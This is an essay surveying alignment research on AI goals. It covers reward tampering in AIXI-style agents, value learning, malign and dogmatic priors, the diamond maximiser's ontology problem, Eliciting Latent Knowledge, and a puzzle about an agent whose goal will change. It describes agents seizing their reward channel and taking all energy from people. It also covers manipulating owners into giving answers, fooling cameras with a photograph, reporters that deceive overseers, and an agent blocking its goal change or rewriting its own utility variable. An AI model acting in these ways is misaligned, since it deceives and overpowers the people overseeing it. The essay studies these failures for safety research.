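Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne give a general argument of this kind in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter summarise it in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper showing a different number in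 front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent maximises the number the camera sees.

This conclusion depends on four assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment. It must rationally weigh what it would gain by learning against what it would give up. It must not have a strong initial bias towards the hypothesis about the box, and the experiment must sacrifice little reward under either hypothesis. AIXI meets the first two assumptions about as well as any agent could. In the factory, the third depends on the difference in program length and the fourth on the number of days left. Cohen accepts that the third can fail for an agent that has only ever played chess, because a world consisting of a chessboard is simpler to describe than a world with a computer that simulates one.

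The argument that tampering would be catastrophic needs two more assumptions. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in any contest that can be won. More energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans, so the agent would try to use all of it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would leave people without the energy they need to survive.

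The last two assumptions are the least secure because they concern what is physically and politically possible, which the equation doesn't cover. The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope also dispute the starting point, arguing that training a system with rewards need not make it pursue reward. That is a serious objection to applying the argument to trained neural networks, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, whose equation explicitly maximises predicted reward.

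### Why the owner cannot just write "paperclips"

The owner might try to avoid the problem by replacing the rewards in the equation with a function that counts paperclips. Armstrong assumed in *General purpose intelligence* that this would work, until a commenter corrected him.

AIXI's predictor makes it hard to define a function that counts paperclips, because its programs share no ontology, or set of objects and properties in which they describe the world. One program might track every atom in the factory, another might keep a list of objects, and a third might contain a compressed description of camera images with no objects in it. Code that finds paperclips in the second program's list would find nothing in the other two. The programs have in common only that they take actions and produce observations and rewards, so a function that works for all of them has to be about those inputs and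 outputs.

Cohen describes the same difficulty in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, when the host asks why one can't just tell the agent to make the world better. He answers that the agent has its actions, its observations and now a string of text, and nobody knows where in the action-selecting program the text should go. An engineer could have a second program read the text and grade the camera footage, but the agent would receive that grade as another number from outside and could try to control it too.

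### Three attempts at a repair

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn what to value. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Value learning*, Dewey's agent resembles AIXI but starts with a pool of possible utility functions. Given a history h of actions and observations, it assigns each function U in the pool a probability P(U | h) of being the right one. It scores the history by summing P(U | h) × U(h) over the pool, and chooses actions by the expected score.

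Suppose the agent could make 100 paperclips or 10 cups, and thinks its owner is equally likely to want either. If it makes paperclips without asking, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If it asks first and obeys, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so it asks. But suppose it could also bully the owner into saying "paperclips". *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would have in that future. If a forced answer counts as sincere under P, the agent would then be certain that the owner wants paperclips, and bullying would score 100. If a forced answer is no evidence under P, bullying scores 50 and asking is better.

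Dewey's agent has no reward signal, so it has no reason to seize one. But the difficult part of specifying the goal is now writing P, which has to correctly define what counts as good evidence about the owner's wishes in every situation the agent could create.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) applies the utility function to the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, whom he can't see or hear while he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and from this model he judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes his observations without changing what he thinks is happening to the dogs.

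His agent works in two steps. It finds the single program q that best explains its history, taking into account both how well the program fits and how short it is. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the program's internal states. In the factory, z would include the number of paperclips. If the agent advanced the counter by hand, its model would still contain no new paperclips and the score wouldn't rise.

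Because the agent uses one program at a time, it has only one ontology to deal with. But the programmer doesn't know that ontology in advance, so the utility function has to begin as a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures. Once the agent has learned a model, it matches the specification to something in the model. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this matching exists. If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking.

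He proves for a small example that such an agent would not deceive itself. Its world contains three hidden yes-or-no variables that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them breaks the pattern. The agent observes two of them and scores a point when it guesses the third. It also has a switch that replaces its observations with anything it likes, a simple form of the "delusion box" that other researchers had proposed. With the switch off, the agent always knows the answer, because the third variable copies one the agent saw a step earlier. It leaves the switch off because its guesses would be right only 96% of the time after seven steps with the switch on, and 72% after seventy.

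Hibbard acknowledges that examples don't prove the result for a whole class of agents. The argument also depends on the agent needing new observations. In a world without chance events, an agent that had learned the pattern perfectly would lose nothing by turning the switch on, though it would also gain nothing because its score depends on the hidden variable.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep AIXI's full mixture of programs but replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of the history determines the utility as closely as one likes, whatever happens later. One example is a total in which each day's paperclips are worth half as much as the previous day's, provided there is a limit to how many the agent can observe in a day.

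Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists for a continuous function, but without continuity there may be none. In one of their examples, the agent can press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5, and at step 100 it earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best.

Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide how to treat programs that stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI's mixture has to include them. One interpretation is that the agent dies when the output stops, and its utility is the value of the shortened history. The other is that the program makes no prediction about what comes next. For this second case, they explore a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

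These interpretations can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose every day's reward is between −1 and 0 and the agent expects about −0.5 a day. If silence means death, the agent should seek it because it ends the losses. If silence means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, it should expect −1 a day after silence and avoid it. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation adds no reward, as death does.

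Wyeth and Hutter's analysis, which they describe as exploratory, greatly widens the choice of goals. Because the history includes actions, an owner could give a score of zero to any history in which the agent turns the counter. But the scoring function still has access only to the record of actions and observations, not to the paperclips themselves, so the owner would have to recognise every form of tampering from that record.

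### A prior that can dictate the policy

The predictor affects what the scorer can refer to, but it can also determine what the agent does when the scorer stays the same. AIXI's weights depend on program length, which depends on which universal Turing machine (a computer that can run any program) the designer picks. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence. They then prove that the choice can matter a great deal for AIXI.

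"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" starts from any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. It then defines an environment that behaves as AIXI's usual mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it, an outcome the paper calls "hell". The paper's new prior, which it calls a dogmatic prior, weights this environment and the usual mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

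Suppose ε is 0.1 and average rewards run from 0 to 1. The threatening environment then has a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%. AIXI expects an average reward of 0.15 from doing nothing, because the owner gives it a small reward for standing by. It would expect 0.9 from bending wire under the usual mixture, but only 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.08, under the new prior, so it does nothing.

AIXI also never learns that the threat was empty. While it does nothing, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict the same things, so no observation can change their relative odds. A predictor that only watched would have the same 91% belief, but it would see what happened whenever somebody else bent wire. AIXI can't see this because its own actions determine which predictions get tested.

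The theorem covers every computable policy, as long as AIXI expects more than ε reward from following it. If AIXI's lifetime is fixed, for any policy, computable or not, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it to the end. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to other classes of environment.

This complicates the idea that AIXI is goal-directed because we can predict its behaviour from its goal. Someone who knew only that it maximised reward would expect it to bend wire. To predict its behaviour correctly, an observer must also know its prior, and for this AIXI the prediction depends almost entirely on the prior.

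One could object that nobody would choose such a peculiar machine. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they have trouble saying what a natural one would be. Requiring that the new machine and a standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program may not rule it out. For ε = 0.1, the new machine needs only four extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine needs a program roughly as long as the descriptions of the standard machine, the rule and ε combined, which is short if the rule is as simple as doing nothing. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

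Extra exploration is a better remedy. BayesExp, a method Tor Lattimore developed in 2013, eventually does as well as possible on average, whichever machine the designer chose. But to do so, it has to try actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by falling into a trap, because the best possible reward there may be very low. An agent that cares only about its next reward is safe from the dogmatic prior in tasks where it just predicts the next symbol, because it ignores threats of future punishment.

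### Short programs with inhabitants

A dogmatic prior requires a strange choice of universal Turing machine, but Paul Christiano argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016) that something similar could happen with an ordinary one.

Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent life could evolve in some of them. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's weighting to make important decisions. They could then take control of whichever part of their universe the program reads as its output, and use it to reproduce the observations of someone making such a decision. As long as they did this accurately, their program would stay in the mixture. When a decision mattered to them, they could change the output to influence it, which would make the prior "malign" even though nobody had designed it to be.

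For this to matter, their program would need a large share of the weight. Christiano thinks it might have one, because the straightforward program must describe physics and then specify which camera in the universe produces the observations. The simulated civilisation's program can leave out some of the bits that specify the camera, because the civilisation can work out for itself which observers are worth influencing. If this saved ten bits overall, its program would have 1,024 times the weight of the straightforward one.

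Nobody has done this calculation convincingly, and it could easily come out the other way. The inhabitants' program still has to specify a universe with life in it and a place to read the output. The inhabitants would have to divide their efforts among many possible targets, and civilisations in other programs might want different outputs. They would also need to estimate a mixture that no computer can calculate exactly and that contains their own program. The result may also depend on the choice of machine, since a language that can describe our physics very briefly would favour the straightforward program.

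Another reply is that Solomonoff's limit on errors stops the inhabitants from misleading a predictor indefinitely, because their program loses weight to programs that were right each time they send a false prediction. This is less reassuring for an agent like AIXI than for a daily weather forecaster, because the limit doesn't restrict when the errors happen, and one false forecast about an irreversible action could be enough.

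The most practical reply is that a program that simulates a civilisation's history to predict one camera would take vastly longer to run than a direct model of the camera. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior would greatly lower the simulation's weight because it is so slow, and a predictor on a real computer couldn't run it. AIXI ignores running time, which is one reason nobody can build it.

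## Counting paperclips or diamonds inside a learned model of the world

Hibbard's agent can count paperclips only if an algorithm can find them in whatever model the agent has learned, and Hibbard assumed that such an algorithm exists. The diamond maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to create as much diamond as possible, is the standard example for studying how hard it would be to write such an algorithm.

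Diamond is a convenient goal because it can be defined chemically. In Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, the agent counts carbon atoms joined by covalent bonds (shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Each atom adds to the score as long as it keeps its four bonds. The agent also gets unlimited computing power. If this agent is still hard to program, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is hard to give a machine a goal.

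Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons why it is hard to count diamonds inside a learned model. Physicists may not yet know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they do, the programmer may not know how the model represents carbon atoms, and so can't write a scorer that finds them.

### A scorer written for atoms

Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. They restrict the predictor to models in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. Each atom is an entry that gives its atomic number (6 for carbon) and lists the atoms it is bonded to. The scorer counts the carbon entries that list exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic because it is AIXI with atomic worlds in place of arbitrary programs.

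Eventually the agent will see the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A chemist would adopt a new model, but AIXI-atomic can only model a universe as made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such model that fits the results describes a universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The scorer then counts diamonds in the universe around that computer. A diamond in front of the camera scores nothing, since in this model it is part of the simulation. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

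Adding nuclear models to the predictor doesn't help if the scorer stays the same. Suppose the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to a nuclear model and 0.1% to the enormous computer. If the nuclear model is right, running a diamond press would make 1,000 diamonds and flashing a strange signal at the camera would make none. If the computer exists, the press would make none outside it, but the signal might persuade whoever runs it to make five. The nuclear model has no entries of type 6, so the scorer counts no diamonds there. The press scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0 and the signal scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, so the agent flashes the signal, just as it would if it were certain the computer existed.

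People would want the agent to decide that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. Writing today's physics into the scorer would repeat the mistake if quantum fields turned out not to be fundamental.

The scorer could also fail without any new physics. A realistic agent would model an aeroplane's wing as a shape when working on aerodynamics and as atoms when working on chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a scorer that read the old representation would stop working. According to Arbital, this would probably happen long before the agent discovered new physics.

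One remedy is to search the model for a structure instead of a particular entry. Arbital suggests looking for things that are made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and that are bonded to four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. This would work whatever labels the model used. But the description fits only carbon-12. It excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons but still meets the definition in *Diamond maximizer*.

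A programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have decided which was right. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who knows every relevant fact about chimpanzees' brains still has to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Rebinding a goal can therefore require a new decision about values. The agent could ask its programmers, but then it also needs a definition of "programmer" that still works after the model changes.

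### Translating a utility function between models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one. He starts by looking for a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability φ(t | s) for each state t of the old one. The new utility of s is then the average old utility of the states it maps to:

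U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summing over the old states t.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from the old model back to the new one, so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer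 search for the two maps with the smallest total.

The best result maps the squares as follows. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand one step from the right end of the old corridor.

| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one step from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
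| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Both columns look sensible, but the match between the models is only approximate. If the agent moves right from square 4, the translation goes to old square 3, then old square 4, then new square 5, which is correct. If the agent moves right from square 3, the middle square, it should arrive in square 4, but the translation puts it there only 36% of the time. It puts the agent in square 5 about 50% of the time and leaves it in square 3 the other 14%.

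De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It needs a finite list of states, it would take far too long with large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. His search also got stuck on different answers in different runs, so he ran it ten times and kept the best answer.

A worse difficulty is that the method compares only how states behave and what the sensors register. Suppose both models contain a state with a genuine diamond on a pedestal and another with a perfect fake, and the two states look the same and respond identically to everything the agent can do. Then a map that swaps the two states matches the models as well as one that doesn't, so a utility function that gave 1 to genuine diamonds could give 1 to fakes instead. The names of the states can't help choose between the maps, because de Blanc requires the map to ignore them.

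### Values that refer to a person's own model

A scorer that is supposed to satisfy a person faces the same difficulty with the person's model, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things they infer but never observe directly, such as the happiness of strangers. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a good life, and may never find out. Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables. Wentworth argues that human values are functions of the latent variables in human models, and that these variables may correspond to nothing in the world or in an AI's model, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

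*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a formula that helps to show what is missing. Let λ(h, f) be the extent to which feature f is present in a possible history h, and let R(f) be how much the person likes that feature. The value of the history is

G(h) = Σ λ(h, f) × R(f), summing over all features f.

An AI could learn from interviews that R is large for happy ghosts and still be unable to compute λ, because its model contains no ghosts. It could set λ to zero, but someone who cared about their grandmother's ghost might want that concern to transfer to her grave or her reputation, and the formula doesn't determine whether it should.

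Wentworth shows how the obvious ways around the problem fail. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they will rank a world low when the pictures include mass graves but won't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. If it asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions may not fit their models of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a medieval farmer's. Watching what people do also fails, because the AI can't infer from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices can't affect.

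An AI that uses the person's model inherits that model's mistakes, and an AI that uses a better model may find nothing in it that the person's values apply to. Wentworth sees hope for some concepts. The pattern that people call a tree, for example, occurs all over the world, and even an alien would find it useful for making predictions.

### The vault

A photograph of a diamond can look just like a real diamond through a security camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses this example to study the problem in a predictor-scorer agent that guards a diamond.

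The vault has many sensors and moving parts. The predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate examples of forecast footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The agent then searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted rating. Many of the possible sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

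Suppose locking the doors leaves a 5% chance that a thief gets in and the footage shows an empty pedestal. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens guarantees footage of a diamond. If footage with a diamond rates 1 and footage without one rates 0, locking the doors scores 0.95 and taping up the photograph scores 1. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to depend on adding sensors faster than their own security system can find ways around them.

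They start instead from the fact that the predictor can forecast this footage only if its internal calculations take the photograph into account. Those calculations must therefore contain the information that the camera is unreliable, even though it doesn't appear in the output. Researchers call such information latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an additional part that uses the calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer were no, people could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

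The simplest way to train a reporter is to use situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether its position is on the pedestal.
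- The human simulator takes the actions and the forecast footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator and the simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened, which covers all the training questions. With a perfectly placed photograph, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes, so a search that relied on the simulator would again choose the photograph. Mistakes in the training answers make this worse because they lead training to favour the simulator. If people misjudge 50 of 10,000 examples, the simulator matches all 10,000 answers and the translator matches only 9,950.

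One proposed fix has a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what happened, then supplies the training answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulated this observer would give wrong answers in training, while the direct translator would give right ones.

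The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's answers as well as the direct translator does. But if the agent later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the thorough observer sees nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues consider teaching people more with AI's help, and then replacing the human model with the best one a computer can find. This replacement brings back the diamond maximiser's problem, because the best model might have no variable for diamonds, and people couldn't use it to label anything except the footage.

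They also consider favouring the simpler reporter instead of improving the training answers. The direct translator might well be simpler, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Whether it is depends on how far the predictor's model is from ours. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code, and the translator takes 300 lines for each level of description between people's concepts and the predictor's. The translator is shorter if the predictor works with solid objects (300 lines), molecules (600) or atoms (900), but longer if it works with fields (1,200).

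These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible predictor that would make it fail, because they want a method that still works with systems much more capable than people. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledged that every training method the organisation had thought of failed by this standard. Christiano still put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50%.

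### Theorems and experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent's concept must be available in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same forecasts about two observations. Each uses a latent variable to explain the connection between the observations, so that once the variable is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

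She has that guarantee if and only if each observation alone determines her variable. For example, in a gas that has settled to an even temperature, either of two distant regions reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the regions give no further information about each other. The condition is necessary because Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from that observation alone. The same argument applies to the second. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

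This improves on de Blanc's method, which looks for the best available map without guaranteeing that the map preserves what matters. But it still gives no guarantee in the vault example, because if the two observations are the morning's and the evening's footage, neither shows whether the diamond is genuine or a perfect fake. The owner would need an observation that would differ if the diamond were fake, such as a laboratory test result. Wentworth and Lorell also note that for some sets of observations, no variable meets the conditions.

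The problem of the two reporters would remain even if people and machines used identical concepts. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume identical concepts in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. They say this also applies to systems that only answer questions, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

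The theorem about a perfect evaluator is weaker than the paper's title. It shows that a training method can't guarantee honesty if it doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, but it doesn't show that such methods usually fail. A method that examined the agent's internal calculations, or that happened to favour direct translation, could still work.

Researchers have begun to build reporters that do examine internal calculations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an oracle, a language model that receives a question in English and another model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. The oracle learns from questions with known answers, such as what text comes before or after a passage. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that more training can make an oracle worse. In its experiments, an oracle trained on activations from models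 that had learned to keep a secret word could develop a blind spot for particular concepts.

It also isn't clear that the readable signal is truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In the test, the model had to play a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements rather than true ones. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the others, but they did poorly on this test and on lies meant to please the user. A probe can therefore look like a direct translator until someone tests it on cases where the truth differs from what the user expects.

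*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. Its experiment used hard questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Some training examples had the model call that answer true, matching its apparent belief, and others had it call the answer false, matching the facts. Training that matched the model's beliefs made it considerably more honest in new situations, but most of this effect disappeared when the training matched only the facts. Training therefore seems able to reinforce honest reporting. But the researchers could choose the right examples only because repeated questioning had revealed what the model believed, and the vault's owner has no such check on what the predictor has worked out about the diamond.

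Other methods try not to rely on people giving reliable answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost after being trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, without using the correct answers. It's unclear whether this would help if all the models had learned to simulate the same people, since their answers would predict one another very well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training example with the quality of its evaluator, then asking the model for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate to an evaluator absent from its training data, and it might extrapolate to a cleverer human who can still be fooled by the photograph.

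Most of the models in these experiments are also much easier cases than the vault. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its models acquired their secrets in a single round of training, and that a person might uncover them just by talking to the models for longer. *Did you lie?* (2026) questions whether test models hold the beliefs that researchers attribute to them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a more natural case, Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have correct information on sensitive topics but learned in training to conceal it. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it was among the best ways to bring out the information. But the researchers already knew the facts, so they could recognise a correct answer.

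The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to explaining how networks produce their outputs. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC still aims to tell a forecast of a safe diamond from a forecast of a convincing picture. The predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond because the diamond is there. ARC hopes to explain these normal forecasts and flag any forecast that has a different explanation. ARC's executive director calls this programme "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

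### Whether ordinary concepts are good enough

A sceptic could reply that people don't have exact goals either. A jeweller who has never thought about carbon-14 can still buy diamonds, and people can want a happy family without defining "family" in terms of quantum fields. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolution spread human values over many different mechanisms, with no single utility function, and that language models absorb similarly varied values from human writing. It rejects as a fallacy the idea that one rigid goal could determine all the decisions of a flexible intelligence.

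The claim about rigid goals is weak because an agent with a fixed goal can still change its means whenever its forecasts change, as the paperclip-counting agent did when it bought wire. The argument's better point is that nobody needs to write the goal by hand, since a system that learns ordinary concepts from people can also learn how people extend them to new cases.

A commenter on Arbital's page makes a similar objection. The diamond maximiser looks so easy that it tempts people to write out a model of the world and say what diamond is, which the commenter considers a dead end even for diamonds. An agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could revise that idea along with its physics. According to the commenter, Nick Bostrom independently raised the same objection. (The commenter does accept that it is a real problem to get agents to pursue things in the world, but thinks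 this is a strange way to describe it.)

There is good evidence that concepts carry over between minds. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain much that people can interpret, and that engineers can often merge parts of different networks. Any good language model can explain that carbon-14 is a form of carbon. AIXI-atomic's mistake therefore seems peculiar to it. A system with a rich, learned concept of diamond would probably not stop counting diamonds because it learned about protons.

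The reply works less well for the vault, which involves no exotic physics or disputed concepts. Everyone understands that a photograph of a diamond isn't a diamond, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor's model includes this distinction. A capable predictor will represent both where the diamond is and what people will believe about it. Greater capability improves both representations, so it doesn't determine which one the reporter will use or which one the scorer will reward.

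Loose concepts also work well for people partly because people consider few options and can correct one another. The vault's search may consider millions of plans, and, as with the oracle, a long search makes small errors matter much more. An agent unsure about carbon-14 could ask its owner, who could decide. With the photograph, though, the owner would see the same footage as before and have no reason to think there was anything to decide.

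## The cup-making agent that knows its goal will change

Even if a scorer can find every cup in the predictor's model, knowing that the agent wants cups may not be enough to tell what it will do, because that also depends on how it treats a future in which it wants something else. LessWrong user DL posted a puzzle about this in late 2024. An agent has the terminal goal of producing cups, and it knows that on New Year's Eve this goal will change to producing paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. When will it start the factory?

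In the first version, which DL posted in the comments on *Alignment is not intelligent*, the factory takes six hours to begin production. When DL tried the question on three chatbots, the answer from ChatGPT and Gemini was 18:00 on 31 December, so that the first paperclips would arrive at midnight, and the answer from Claude was midnight. DL then posted the puzzle separately as *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* and argued for starting the factory at once.

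DL defines intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes. The agent already knows that paperclips will be the desired outcome from 1 January, so DL thinks an intelligent agent would start preparing. DL concludes that intelligence can conflict with a terminal goal, and that the orthogonality thesis must be wrong.

One reader replied that the answer depends on the details of the algorithm, and asked whether DL had tried writing code. If the code picks the option that leads to the most cups and breaks ties randomly, the agent will choose randomly, because starting the factory doesn't change the number of cups. DL didn't want to go into code, and objected that a smarter agent would notice that other things might matter more than cups. But the objection works only if "matter more" has a meaning apart from the scorer, and nothing else in a predictor-scorer agent ranks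 the options.

### Three scorers that fit the puzzle

Suppose it is noon on 31 December. A kiln will make 50 cups by midnight whatever the agent does, and then shut down. The factory makes 100 paperclips an hour, beginning six hours after the agent starts it. Each scorer below adds one point for each cup or paperclip it counts until the end of 1 January.

- The cup counter counts cups, whenever the agent or the kiln makes them.
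- The stored-function scorer uses a variable called "utility", which holds the agent's current goal. For each hour, it adds the number that the function stored there at that hour will return. The stored function counts cups until midnight and paperclips afterwards, unless something alters it.
- The dated scorer counts cups made before midnight and paperclips made after it. This rule never changes.

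| What the agent does | Cup counter | Stored-function scorer | Dated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the factory at noon | 50 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Starts the factory at 18:00 | 50 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Starts the factory at midnight | 50 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| Blocks the change of goal and makes 50 more cups on 1 January | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Makes the stored function return 1,000 every hour | 50 | 36,000 | 50 |

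DL's puzzle includes only the factory options. The cup counter gives them all the same score, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. If the agent tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to start the factory or wait, it has a 99.9% chance of starting the factory within ten minutes. An observer might think it was preparing for its future goal. If the program instead takes the first option on its list, and that option is to wait, the agent will do nothing until midnight. An observer might then conclude that it was not preparing for its future goal, though neither agent cares about paperclips yet.

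The other two scorers give an early start a higher score, but they score noon and 18:00 equally, because neither gives points for the 600 paperclips that an agent starting at noon would make before midnight. DL argued that when the goal changes, it is better to have some paperclips already. That would be true for a scorer that counted the paperclips in existence on 1 January, which would score noon higher than 18:00. The puzzle also doesn't specify whether the scorer counts those paperclips, or how many paperclips are worth one cup.

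Another LessWrong user, Austin Long, suggested changes to the puzzle that make the cup counter choose differently from the other two scorers. If starting the factory before midnight reduced the number of cups by one, the cup counter would give 49 to an early start and 50 to waiting, so the agent would wait until its goal changed. The other two would still score an early start higher, by 2,449 to 1,850. Long also pointed out that an agent that cared only about cups would try to stop the change of goal if it could. In the table, it blocks the change because that leads to 100 cups instead of 50.

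The stored-function scorer and the dated scorer agree about the factory but not about rewriting the stored function. Rewriting it to return 1,000 every hour produces no cups or paperclips, so the dated scorer gives this option no points, while the stored-function scorer gives it 36,000, far more than any other option. The reader who asked about code thought DL had an agent with the stored-function scorer in mind, and called it a "variable-called-utility maximizer", as opposed to an agent that tries to maximise cups.

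Another of DL's examples supports this reading. DL imagined a paperclip maximiser that knows it will want happiness in a week, and listed four possible outcomes: it wants paperclips and has them, wants paperclips but has happiness, wants happiness but has paperclips, or wants happiness and has it. DL considered the first and last better because the agent has what it wants at the time. But if only the match between wants and results counts, changing the wants is as good as changing the results, and usually easier.

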